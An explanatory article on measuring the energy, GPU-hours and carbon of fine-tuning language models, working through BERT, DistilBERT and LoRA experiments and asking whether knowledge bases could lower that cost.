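# The energy and GPU-hour cost of fine-tuning language models for a task, and whether knowledge bases can reduce it

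## How the cost of adapting a model is counted

Fine-tuning is further training that fits an existing language model to one task or subject, such as answering medical questions or sorting film reviews into positive and negative. It uses electricity and time on expensive processors, and an organisation must repeat it if it keeps many specialised models or its facts go out of date. A knowledge base is any store of facts that a model consults outside its ordinary weights. It could save energy because a model doesn't need to be trained on facts it can look up, but looking them up also uses energy on every question. Comparing the two requires a common measure, and the measures in general use do not always give consistent results.

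### Training a model and using it

A language model is a program that predicts missing or upcoming text using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It reads and produces text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Pre-training is the first and most general stage of training. The weights start out random, the model predicts a token, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have improved it. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text. Even a small model listed in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Grammar and facts end up in the same weights, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other.

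Fine-tuning runs the same procedure as pre-training on far fewer examples, all from the task at hand. Many practitioners now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, found few published energy figures for fine-tuning. In the figures they found, fine-tuning used much less energy than pre-training, but they add that the number of specialised variants may make the total considerable.

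Inference is running the finished model, whose weights no longer change, to produce an answer. Each answer takes little computation, but the model produces a great many. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu et al., 2025) cites reports that inference makes up 80–90% of all demand for machine-learning computation. A method that reduces training but adds computation to every answer may therefore save nothing overall.

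A user can also adapt a model without changing its weights. In-context learning means putting worked examples or facts in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates part of this by using a search program to find relevant stored passages and add them to the prompt.

A knowledge base could reduce computation at three points. In pre-training, a model might need fewer weights or less text if it can look up facts instead of storing them in its weights. Task training might shrink or disappear if the right passages are supplied with the question. When a fact changes, someone can edit a record instead of training the model again. Only developers who build new models gain from the pre-training saving, because that energy has already been used by the time anyone downloads a finished model.

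Knowledge bases come in several forms. The most familiar is a set of documents cut into passages, with an index for finding the passages closest to a question. Others store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Warsaw, capital of, Poland". A third form supplies ready-made vectors (lists of numbers) to the model's attention mechanism. Attention normally compares a vector for the current token with "key" vectors for other tokens and blends in the matching "value" vectors, so a store of key-value vectors lets the model attend to a fact without reading it as text. Developers can also give a model large lookup tables and train their entries during pre-training. The model then uses a short run of tokens to look up a few entries and leaves the rest of the table out of the calculation.

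### From GPU-hours to kilowatt-hours and carbon

Nearly all this work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications at once. One GPU in use for one hour is a GPU-hour. It is a convenient unit, but it is not an amount of energy. For that one also needs the power, the rate at which the chip draws electricity, in watts. A thousand watts for an hour make one kilowatt-hour (kWh). The building spends further electricity on cooling and other overheads, and Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues (2023), in *LLMCarbon*, use the standard measure for this, power usage effectiveness (PUE): the data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing hardware uses. The estimate is then

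energy (kWh) = GPUs × hours × average power per GPU (kW) × PUE

Eight GPUs running for ten hours make 80 GPU-hours. At an average of 400 W each, they use 32 kWh, and a PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 38.4 kWh. An average of 400 W is fairly high. *Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations* (2025) models Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre GPU, as drawing 400 W at full load and 100 W when idle. If the GPUs sat idle for the same ten hours, they would still use 9.6 kWh, including the PUE.

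This formula applies PUE to the GPUs' energy alone, but PUE is the ratio of a facility's total energy to the energy of all its computing hardware. The formula therefore leaves out the energy used by CPUs, memory and disks, unless the power figure already includes them. Chung and colleagues put GPUs at 50–70% of a data centre's provisioned power. If energy divides in the same proportions, the 32 kWh of GPU energy corresponds to 46–64 kWh for the whole facility, so the formula's 38.4 kWh is too low.

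Carbon takes one more multiplication:

carbon = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

Carbon intensity is the weight of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a grid emits per kilowatt-hour. CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the documentation of a widely used software meter, gives 350 g for the United States as a whole, so the example run would emit about 13 kg. State figures range from 24 g in Vermont to 893 g in West Virginia, so the same run would emit about 0.9 kg in Vermont and 34 kg in West Virginia.

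### Counting the arithmetic

Before anyone has run anything, the usual way to estimate cost is to count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual multiplications and additions. Two rules of thumb cover most cases:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

inference FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Researchers often write these as 6ND and 2ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives them. Almost all the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. When a token passes through the model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which gives the 2 in 2ND. Inference uses only this forward pass.

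Training then needs a backward pass to find out how to change the weights. Suppose a layer computes C = AB, where A holds the inputs and B the weights, and let G be the rate at which the error changes with C. The algorithm needs AᵀG, which tells it how to adjust this layer's weights. It also needs GBᵀ, which carries the correction back to the layer before. Each product costs as much as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass adds 4 operations per weight to the forward pass's 2. A training token therefore costs about three times as much as an inference token. (Freezing weights, as LoRA does, avoids AᵀG for the frozen matrices but not GBᵀ.)

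The rules give a rough estimate of when fine-tuning takes less compute than adding retrieved text to every prompt. Fine-tuning a model with N parameters on T tokens takes 6NT floating-point operations, and processing r tokens of retrieved text takes 2Nr per query. The totals are equal after 3T/r queries, whatever the size of the model. With 10 million training tokens and 1,000 retrieved tokens per query, that is 30,000 queries. The estimate leaves out the search itself and any difference in accuracy, and it assumes that both methods use the same model.

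These rules ignore the part of attention that compares every token with every other, which grows with the square of the text's length. How To Scale Your Model calculates that in training this part overtakes the rest of the computation once the text has more tokens than eight times the model's width, the length of the vector that represents each token. For a width of about 8,000, the threshold is about 64,000 tokens, longer than most prompts with a few retrieved passages. In "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only some of their weights, only the weights in use count.

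Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. The European Commission's formula multiplies the number of GPUs, the seconds of use, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. Its example uses 300 trillion operations a second for an A100 and a share of 50%. At those values, the 80 GPU-hours above come to about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, enough by the 6ND rule to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens. The share achieved is the uncertain input. Faiz and colleagues cite 47% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, on about 1,500 well-arranged GPUs, and 19.7% on 10,000 poorly arranged GPUs. At the lower share, the same computation takes more than twice as many GPU-hours.

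### How a software meter works

CodeCarbon is a Python library that a researcher starts before a run and stops after it. Its *Track Carbon Emissions with HuggingFace Transformers* shows the few lines of code needed to meter the fine-tuning of a small model on film reviews. Every 15 seconds, the library takes readings for the GPU, the central processor (CPU) and the memory, and adds up the energy. The quality of these readings varies considerably.

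CodeCarbon's best energy reading is the one for the GPU. Recent Nvidia GPUs keep a running total of the energy they have used, and CodeCarbon subtracts the previous total from the current one. If a GPU has no such counter, CodeCarbon samples its power once a second and misses any changes between samples. If the machine lacks the right software library, CodeCarbon leaves out the GPU's energy. On a shared GPU, it overcounts by attributing the whole GPU's energy to one user's run.

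For the CPU, the program looks for a similar set of counters, called RAPL, which many systems hide from ordinary users. If it can't read them, it estimates power as rated power × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³), where load runs from 0 to 1, so a half-busy processor counts for 21% of its rating. According to the documentation, this curve was not fitted to data. CodeCarbon's *Improve Measurement Accuracy with RAPL* reports that, on the processors its developers profiled, estimates from load and rated power ranged from 60% below the RAPL reading to 190% above it.

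CodeCarbon's figure for memory power is mostly a guess. The program infers the number of memory modules from the total capacity and allots up to 5 W to each. It assigns 38 W to both a server with 128 GB and one with a terabyte. It does not model disks or network traffic. These components matter little in most training runs, but a knowledge base may rely on exactly these, and CodeCarbon can miss nearly all the energy that a large index uses.

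The program sets PUE to 1.0 unless the user changes it. If it cannot locate the machine, it uses a world average carbon intensity of 475 g per kWh and does not record the substitution in the output file. That figure is about twenty times too high for a machine in Vermont. The program also omits emissions from making the hardware. Faiz and colleagues, citing work on a Meta data centre, put these at about half of a language model's operating emissions.

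Software can underestimate the energy a computer uses. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) compared several programs with a physical power meter on a research cluster. CodeCarbon came closest, reporting 96% of the metered energy in one experiment and 80% in another. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) ran 50 image and language models on a workstation plugged into a cheap energy meter and found that the software estimates were consistently 20–30% too low, though it tested only inference on one machine. A consistent shortfall has little effect on a comparison between two similar training runs, and a wall meter can correct it. It distorts the comparison more when one method shifts work to components that the software does not measure.

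### Rated power and real power

Many published energy estimates are calculated without a meter, by multiplying the running time by the chip's rated power, or thermal design power, which is the heat output its cooling must handle. Chung and colleagues compared such estimates with measured GPU energy and found that they were nearly always too high. The largest overestimate was by a factor of 4.1, for a small code-writing model on Nvidia's H100.

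A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must fetch the weights from memory but does only a little arithmetic with them. Its arithmetic units are idle much of the time, and they draw less power when idle. Training and reading a long prompt process many tokens at once, which keeps those units busier. Estimates based on a GPU's rated power can therefore overstate the energy used by generation compared with training or prompt reading.

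Estimates based on rated power can also be too low. Fischer assumed 300 W for the graphics card, the figure in a popular online calculator, but a wall meter measured up to 534 W with the largest models running. The meter covered the whole machine, including the processor and power supply losses. Across the models tested, the estimates ranged from about 40% too low for large models to about 40% too high for small ones.

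### Why the measures disagree

Two hypothetical methods for the same task each run on eight A100s. Method A runs for ten hours in Vermont, at 50% of peak speed and 400 W per chip. Method B runs for fifteen hours in West Virginia, at 15% of peak speed and 200 W per chip.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | B |
| GPU-hours | 80 | 120 | A |
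| Energy at PUE 1.2 | 38.4 kWh | 28.8 kWh | B |
| Carbon | 0.9 kg | 25.7 kg | A |

The winner changes at every row. I made the figures up to do this, but each of the gaps turns up in practice.

Computations with the same FLOP count can take different amounts of time. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) timed layers of image-recognition networks, varying the layers' dimensions while keeping the FLOP count constant. The running times still differed, because a GPU can do some multiplications in parallel more easily than others. An earlier formula for correcting the estimate, fitted on a laptop GPU, did not make it accurate on a newer card. Those networks were not language models, but *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that work on program code, some of which used vastly different amounts of energy despite having similar FLOP counts. It recommends running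 time as a better proxy than FLOPs.

Memory use can also change which model uses more energy. Chung and colleagues compared two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, with 3.8 and 7 billion parameters. By the 2ND rule, the larger should need nearly twice as much computation per token. But the smaller one needs three times as much memory for the keys and values of the text in progress, so the GPU can handle fewer requests at once, which raises the energy used per request. With enough simultaneous requests, the larger model used less energy.

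GPU-hours are misleading mainly when the chips differ. *WattGPU* (2026) considers a lightly used server for an 8-billion-parameter model. Among the GPUs fast enough for the job, the H100 has the highest rated arithmetic per watt, but the study predicts it would draw 43% more power than the older, slower A30. The server runs all day with either GPU, so the H100's extra speed doesn't reduce the GPU-hours.

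A training run's carbon emissions depend on the local electricity grid as well as the energy used. Bahi and colleagues list published estimates of 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes for training GPT-3, and 433 MWh and 24.7 tonnes for BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size. GPT-3 used about three times the energy but emitted about 22 times the carbon. Most of the difference in emissions comes from the grids, and a developer could have changed it by moving the same training run to another country.

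## Fine-tuning BERT, measured against pre-training it

BERT is a language model that Google published in 2018 for analysing text rather than writing it. Its base version has 110 million parameters, very few by present standards. To use it, a developer adds a small output layer for the task (for example, one output for "positive" and one for "negative") and fine-tunes the whole network on labelled examples. This was the standard way to build a language tool for some years, so BERT is a good historical baseline.

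A ratio of pre-training to fine-tuning energy means little if the two figures come from different hardware and different meters. In 2023, researchers avoided this problem by running both stages themselves on two machines in Pennsylvania, one in Pittsburgh with four Nvidia RTX 8000 GPUs and one in Haverford with four A100s. They pre-trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books, hiding some of the words and training the model to guess them, then fine-tuned it on eight datasets. They recorded the energy with CodeCarbon and checked it against plug-in meters, which they read every 15 seconds. Based on these readings, they added about 5% to CodeCarbon's figures for the Pittsburgh machine and 9% for the Haverford machine, a smaller correction than the 20–30% shortfall Fischer found.

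### One pre-training run and eight fine-tuning runs

Pre-training used 368 kWh on the Pittsburgh machine. A fine-tuning run on one of its GPUs used between 0.008 and 0.938 kWh. The last column of the table shows 368 kWh divided by the energy of each run.

| Dataset | Task | GPU-hours | Energy (kWh) | Runs equal to one pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 0.02 | 0.008 | 45,000 |
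| CoNLL 2003 | Find names in text | 0.04 | 0.021 | 18,000 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of short film comments | 0.16 | 0.081 | 4,500 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of full film reviews | 0.30 | 0.151 | 2,400 |
| CoNLL 2012 | Find names in text | 0.41 | 0.207 | 1,800 |
| SQuAD v1 | Find the answer in a passage | 1.05 | 0.537 | 690 |
| SQuAD v2 | The same, with unanswerable questions | 1.56 | 0.795 | 460 |
| MNLI | Does one text follow from another? | 1.86 | 0.938 | 390 |

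RTE and MNLI are nearly the same task, but fine-tuning BERT on MNLI takes more than 100 times as much energy because MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs and RTE has about 2,500. The energy needed to fine-tune BERT therefore depends on the amount of training text, and no single figure applies to every task.

The A100 machine used less energy for every run. A million steps of pre-training took 146 kWh and a little over eight days, about 410 times the 0.356 kWh used by the MNLI run. The ratio was similar in Pittsburgh, so it doesn't seem to depend much on the GPU. The A100 machine's local grid emitted 672.8 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or about 0.31 kg per kWh, and the published pre-training emissions of 44.6 kg are correct at that rate. However, the published emissions for every fine-tuning run except IMDB match a rate of 0.67 kg per kWh, as if the pounds were kilograms. Those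 seven emissions figures are about 2.2 times too high, but the energy figures are unaffected.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that pre-training BERT took 1,507 kWh, which is four times higher than the later Pittsburgh measurement. They combined power readings from short runs with a published training time of 79 hours on 64 Nvidia V100 GPUs, then added 58% for data-centre overheads. Without the overheads, their estimate is about 950 kWh. The remaining gap may come from the hardware, the training recipe or the method of estimation, and nobody can now tell how much each contributed.

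### Why tokens predict the energy

GPUs process examples in batches, and every example in a batch must have the same number of tokens. Software therefore adds meaningless padding tokens to the shorter ones. The GPU multiplies padding by the model's weights just as it does real words, so padding uses energy too. The Pennsylvania researchers found that the number of tokens processed, including padding, predicted the energy use of a fine-tuning run much better than the number of examples did.

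Fine-tuning BERT on IMDB film reviews used nearly twice as much energy as fine-tuning it on SST-2 film comments, although the IMDB run processed far fewer texts, counting repeats. It processed 25,000 reviews five times, or 125,000 in total, while the SST-2 run processed about 67,000 comments three times, or about 202,000 in total. The IMDB run used more energy because its texts are longer. Most of the reviews reach the researchers' limit of 128 tokens, whereas SST-2 consists of sentences and sentence fragments. Processing a review once took about 1.2 milliwatt-hours, three times as much as processing a comment. For SQuAD v1, where the limit was 384 tokens, processing each example once took about 3.1 milliwatt-hours.

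The number of training steps is also a poor guide, because the amount of text processed in each step varies. A step adjusts the weights once after one batch, which here could hold 16 or 32 texts of up to 128 or 384 tokens each.

With one GPU in use, the Pittsburgh machine averaged close to 500 W on all eight datasets, so running time predicted energy use very well. But developers don't know how long a run will take when they are planning it. The researchers recommend using token counts to estimate energy at that stage, because the tokens in a dataset can be counted beforehand.

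### One fine-tuning run in queries

The choice between fine-tuning and a knowledge base also depends on how much energy a fine-tuning run uses compared with a single query. The Pennsylvania study reports this ratio for several datasets, but with errors. The published ratios for RTE, SST-2 and both CoNLL datasets are a tenth of what the study's own figures for energy per example imply, so those four need to be multiplied by ten. The ratio for MNLI is uncertain because its energy per example differs tenfold between two of the study's tables.

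Operation counts give an independent estimate. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so fine-tuning for three rounds on n examples takes about as many operations as answering 3 × 3 × n queries of the same length. That is about 22,000 queries for RTE and about 3.5 million for MNLI. These figures assume the finished model also answers queries in full batches. Answering them one at a time uses the GPU less efficiently and takes more energy per query, so fewer queries would use as much energy as the training run.

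If a knowledge base made the MNLI fine-tuning run unnecessary but doubled the computation for every query, it would initially save less than 1 kWh. The extra computation would use up that saving after about 3.5 million queries. For RTE, the saving would be used up after 22,000 queries.

### DistilBERT: paying more at first to pay less later

Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT is a distilled BERT with half as many layers, so it needs roughly half the computation per token. Someone has to train the large model first, and in the Pennsylvania experiment distillation then used roughly another 184 kWh, about half as much energy as pre-training. Every later fine-tuning run used less energy. On the Pittsburgh machine, the MNLI run fell from 0.938 to 0.481 kWh and the RTE run from 0.0082 to 0.0043 kWh.

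The number of runs that repay the distillation is its energy divided by the saving per run:

- for MNLI, 184 ÷ 0.457 ≈ 400 runs
- for RTE, 184 ÷ 0.0038 ≈ 48,000 runs

The published range is 86 to 47,000 runs. The upper end agrees with this calculation, but the lower end can't be right, and about 400 is a better figure. MNLI offered the largest saving of any dataset, and 86 runs on it would save only 39 kWh.

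The saving also depends on the machine. The researchers describe it as around 50% on the A100s too, but their figures show less for most datasets: 41% for MNLI, 33% for SST-2 and 27% for IMDB. This is probably because the smaller model leaves a fast GPU idle more of the time, while the rest of the computer keeps drawing power.

A single developer is unlikely to fine-tune DistilBERT 400 times on a dataset as large as MNLI, but the model was distilled only once and then published, so the energy savings add up across everyone who fine-tunes it. The calculation also leaves out inference, where the smaller model saves energy on every query, so the energy used for distillation is recovered sooner than calculated.

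### From one run to a whole project

A single run of 0.938 kWh uses little electricity, but most projects need more than one. Random choices made at the start of fine-tuning, such as the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples, affect the accuracy of the result. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT on four datasets that, within each dataset, differed only in these two random choices. Both affected the results to a similar degree. If each run had used as much energy as the RTE run in Pittsburgh, the total would have been 17 kWh. If each had used as much as the SST-2 run, the total would have been 170 kWh, nearly half the energy of a pre-training run.

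One remedy in that work is to stop some runs early, which gave better expected results for the same computing budget. Late training also often adds little. In the Pennsylvania experiment, accuracy on SST-2 rose with the energy spent but was levelling off.

Developers also have to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. The most important is usually the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Developers usually try many combinations and keep the best, and each trial requires another training run.

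Strubell and colleagues gave an early account of how much computing such searches take, using logs from their own project to develop a model that analyses the grammar of sentences and works out who did what to whom. The project ran 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. Some crashed within minutes, while others lasted up to nine days.

| What was trained | Jobs | GPU-hours | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
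| One model | 1 | 120 | $5 |
| Tuning for a new dataset | 24 | 2,880 | $118 |
| The whole project | 4,789 | 239,942 | $9,870 |

The whole project's electricity cost implies that it used about 82,000 kWh, at the assumed price of 12 cents per kWh. A report that gave only the final model's training time would have understated the GPU-hours by a factor of 2,000. Most of that difference came from developing a new model, so the figure of 24 is more relevant to someone who only adapts an existing one.

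That smaller multiplier still changes the comparison with pre-training. Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 24 times would use 22.5 kWh, so 16 developers who each did this would together use as much energy as the pre-training. If each developer skipped the search and fine-tuned only once, it would take about 390 developers to match it. For RTE, it would take nearly 1,900, even with 24 runs each.

The same paper's best-known figure, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide from an automated search for a better network design, was wrong. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) cut it by a factor of 88, to 3.2 tonnes, using details of how Google had run the search and on what hardware. The correction doesn't affect the case study above, which rests on the project's own logs, but it shows how far off an outsider's estimate can be. Patterson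 and colleagues add that the improved design saved 48 tonnes in the training of a single later model, 15 times what the search had emitted, so a search can save more emissions than it produces if enough people use the result.

Searches of this size are still normal. Plum, Körner and colleagues (2026) tuned several BERT-like models on *ltzGLUE*, a set of eight language tests for Luxembourgish, with up to 30 runs per search. The searches took 1,440 runs, and repeating the best settings with other random seeds took 96 more. All the runs together took 59 days of computing, which averages about 55 minutes per run and some 32 runs for each combination of a model and a task.

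### A cheaper search

Some of this computation is avoidable. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) describes TipSweep, a method for finding the learning rate. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, and TipSweep trains only the last one during the search. The blocks below it stay frozen, so the program can compute their outputs once and reuse them in every trial.

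The best learning rate for one block is too high for the full stack. If the program keeps the weights in 32-bit precision, the best rate is inversely proportional to the number of trained blocks. If it updates 16-bit weights directly, the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, because rounding erases many of the smallest updates. For a model of 32 blocks, the developer would divide the one-block rate by 32 in the first case and by about 5.7 in the second.

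We can calculate the saving by hand for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 blocks. If one unit is the computation for a token's forward pass through one block, the output layer takes about 0.65 units per pass, and a backward pass through a block takes 2 units.

- One full training run takes 3 × 32 + 2 × 0.65 = 97.3 units per token.
- Sixteen full runs take about 1,557 units.
- TipSweep takes 31 units to compute the frozen outputs, 16 × 4.3 = 69 for the trials and 97 for the final full run, about 197 in all.

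The shortcut therefore needs about an eighth of the computation. In a test with a 6.7-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues searched five learning rates in about half the GPU-hours of one full run. Including the final run, the total is about 1.5 full runs' worth of GPU time instead of five. They did not measure energy, and the method finds only the learning rate. A developer who also wants to vary the number of training rounds, or to repeat the final run with several seeds, must still do those runs in full.

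### What happens when several GPUs share a run

Splitting a run over several GPUs usually makes it faster but doesn't always save energy. Four GPUs that double the machine's power draw save energy only if they finish the job more than twice as fast.

On the Pittsburgh machine, four GPUs did roughly double the draw, from about 500 W to between 940 and 1,140 W. It did not quadruple because the processor, the memory and other shared parts draw power however many GPUs are at work. For SQuAD v1, the run became 2.8 times faster and used 20% less energy, even though it took 43% more GPU-hours. MNLI used 8% less energy. SST-2, with its short texts, became only 1.8 times faster and used 3% more. (The results for CoNLL 2003 on four GPUs are almost identical to those for CoNLL 2012, a much larger dataset, and are probably a copying error.)

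These results depended on using a batch four times as large on the four GPUs and adjusting the learning rate to match. When the researchers divided the original batch among the GPUs instead, some runs took longer than on one GPU, and some used about twice the energy, because each GPU did too little computation between data exchanges with the others.

A larger set of measurements, in *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026), points the other way. Zoubeirou a Mayaki fine-tuned BERT models of many shapes, from 2 to 12 layers, on a machine with eight older gaming GPUs. Total energy rose with the number of GPUs even as the running time fell, and for small and medium models a single GPU used the least. Energy use also depended on how the GPUs divided the work. In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU processes different examples and stores only a slice of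 the model, fetching the other slices when it needs them. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs divide up the multiplications inside each layer and exchange results at every layer. For a run of average size, sharding used about 2.5 times the energy of a single GPU, and tensor parallelism used nearly 7 times.

The study then fits a formula to 410 configurations. Its starting point is the roofline model, a standard account of what limits a chip: it can calculate no faster than its peak speed, and no faster than memory can supply it with data. The fitted formula is

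energy ∝ C^0.20 × M^0.10 × η^−1.06

where C is the amount of computation, M stands for memory traffic and η is parallel efficiency, the speed-up divided by the number of GPUs. A separate constant covers each way of dividing the work. Doubling the computation would then add only 15% to the energy, while halving the efficiency would double it.

That formula is less reliable than the measurements behind it. The study's theory predicts an exponent for C between 0.5 and 1 when fixed overheads are small, but the formula's exponent is only 0.20. This is probably because overheads were large, since small models leave GPUs idle much of the time. The formula also takes η from speed-up curves fitted to earlier benchmarks, and with the printed constants the curve for tensor parallelism gives an impossible 7.7-fold speed-up on two GPUs. The formula is too inaccurate to budget for large models. Zoubeirou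 a Mayaki applies it to five of them, including GPT-3, as an order-of-magnitude check, and the reported energy is 14 to 74 times the estimates for sharded training.

The measurements themselves are easier to reconcile with those from Pittsburgh. Small models and short texts don't give several GPUs enough work to make up for the extra power and communication, but long texts in large batches can. A hyperparameter search can avoid the communication by running a separate trial on each GPU, because the trials are independent. The trials then also share the power that the rest of the machine draws anyway.

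## LoRA fine-tuning of thirteen models on medical questions

Developers now often adapt models tens or hundreds of times larger than BERT, usually with LoRA. In *Tug of Watts*, Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used to fine-tune thirteen open models this way. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters and came from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. Each was trained on one Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB of memory, to answer multiple-choice medical questions.

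### What the training used and what it gained

The training set had 29,078 questions, 97% from two collections, MedQA and MedMCQA. Each run could go through the set up to five times, but it ended early if the model stopped improving on separate validation questions. The researchers tested every model before and after training and used CodeCarbon to record the energy used for training and testing.

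| Model | Training (kWh) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Test energy before (Wh) | Test energy after (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.069 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 15 | 24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.255 | 48.7 | 49.5 | 22 | 31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 12 | 21 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.257 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 23 | 36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.353 | 54.8 | 62.2 | 23 | 36 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.617 | 51.2 | 56.2 | 26 | 42 |
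| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 22 | 38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.071 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 40 | 54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.820 | 55.2 | 64.0 | 46 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.072 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 38 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.986 | 67.1 | 76.9 | 66 | 64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.367 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 60 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.752 | 74.7 | 81.0 | 77 | 89 |

The runs used little energy, 11.3 kWh for all thirteen. The largest took 7.8 hours and used about three times as much energy as fine-tuning BERT on MNLI in Pittsburgh. Its model has more than 100 times as many parameters as BERT, though MNLI has many more examples. Average power stayed between about 320 and 360 W, so running time predicted energy use well, as it did for BERT. At least 45 W of that power is CodeCarbon's estimate for the machine's two CPUs, because its formula never goes below a tenth of their rated power.

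Model size was a less reliable guide to energy use. Qwen3-8B used almost twice as much energy as Llama-3.1-8B, which used no more than Qwen3-4B. Early stopping is the most likely reason, because it lets a model train for longer if it keeps improving.

Models that used more energy didn't reliably gain more accuracy. Qwen3-8B gained 9.8 points for 1.99 kWh and Qwen3-1.7B gained 7.4 points for 0.35 kWh, but Llama-3.2-3B gained only 0.5 points for 0.45 kWh. The published error margins of about ±3 points are too wide. Each is the typical error of a single test, but the accuracy is an average over nine tests, so its error should be about a third as large. Even with a margin of ±1 point, the gains of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance.

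### Medicine or exam technique?

Six of the nine tests are medical subjects from MMLU, a general exam benchmark that was not in the training data. Qwen3-8B gained 13.3 points on these six, but only 2.7 on MedQA and 1.9 on MedMCQA, which made up most of its training data. About nine tenths of its average gain therefore came from MMLU.

The scoring may explain this. For MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, the test program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model's wording doesn't affect its score. For MMLU, the model has to produce the expected option exactly, and a correct answer phrased differently gets no credit. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored lower on MMLU than Qwen3-4B, which suggests that some of its correct answers were marked wrong because of their wording. Fine-tuning probably improved the form of its answers more than its medical knowledge.

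The training signal could also convey few facts. The researchers trained the models only on the answers, not on the text of the questions. If an answer is a choice among four options, it carries at most 2 bits of information, so all 29,078 answers carry at most about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B even scored about 1.5 points lower on each of the two main collections.

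A knowledge base could replace fine-tuning as a source of facts, but a model that has trouble with the answer format needs instructions or worked examples. Sudhi and colleagues put no examples in the prompt when they tested the models before fine-tuning, so adding some might have produced part of the gain without any training.

### How LoRA works

A layer of a language model multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W. LoRA replaces W with

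W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two narrow matrices, together called an adapter, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has N rows and N columns, A has r rows and N columns, and B has N rows and r columns. The number r is the rank. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, W contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

Training then works as follows:

1. The program fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the model starts out unchanged.
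2. In the forward pass, each layer computes Wx + γB(Ax). Multiplying by A shrinks the input to r numbers, and multiplying by B expands it again.
3. In the backward pass, the program still passes the error signal back through W, because the layer before has its own adapter to train.
4. It skips the gradient of W, which full fine-tuning would compute, because W is frozen.
5. The program computes the much smaller gradients of A and B and updates only those two matrices.

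For each token, LoRA therefore needs only two of the three large products per layer that full fine-tuning computes. Each product takes N² multiplications, and the adapter adds about 6Nr. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, derives this count and concludes that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds as many operations as full fine-tuning. With the dimensions above, the share is 67.4%, and at rank 256 it would be 79%.

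LoRA reduces memory by far more. Full fine-tuning stores a gradient and several other numbers for every weight, which in a common set-up takes 16 bytes per weight, while a weight frozen by LoRA takes 2. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 needs 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning and 142 GB for LoRA, not counting memory for the text being processed. By the same arithmetic, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B would need about 224 GB, nearly five times the memory of the A40 used to train it with LoRA.

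### Why the tuned models used more energy to answer

After training, a developer can calculate W + γBA once and store the result in place of W. This merged model has the same size and shape as the original, so it should use the same energy per token. Yet twelve of the thirteen models used 16% to 75% more energy on the same tests after tuning than before.

Sudhi and colleagues don't explain the increase or say whether they merged the adapters. Unmerged adapters are the most likely cause, because they add multiplications to every layer. In *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, Ko (2025) timed three small models on an A100 and found that adapters made the forward pass 37–77% longer, close to most of the increases in the table. Ko measured training, but inference uses the same forward pass.

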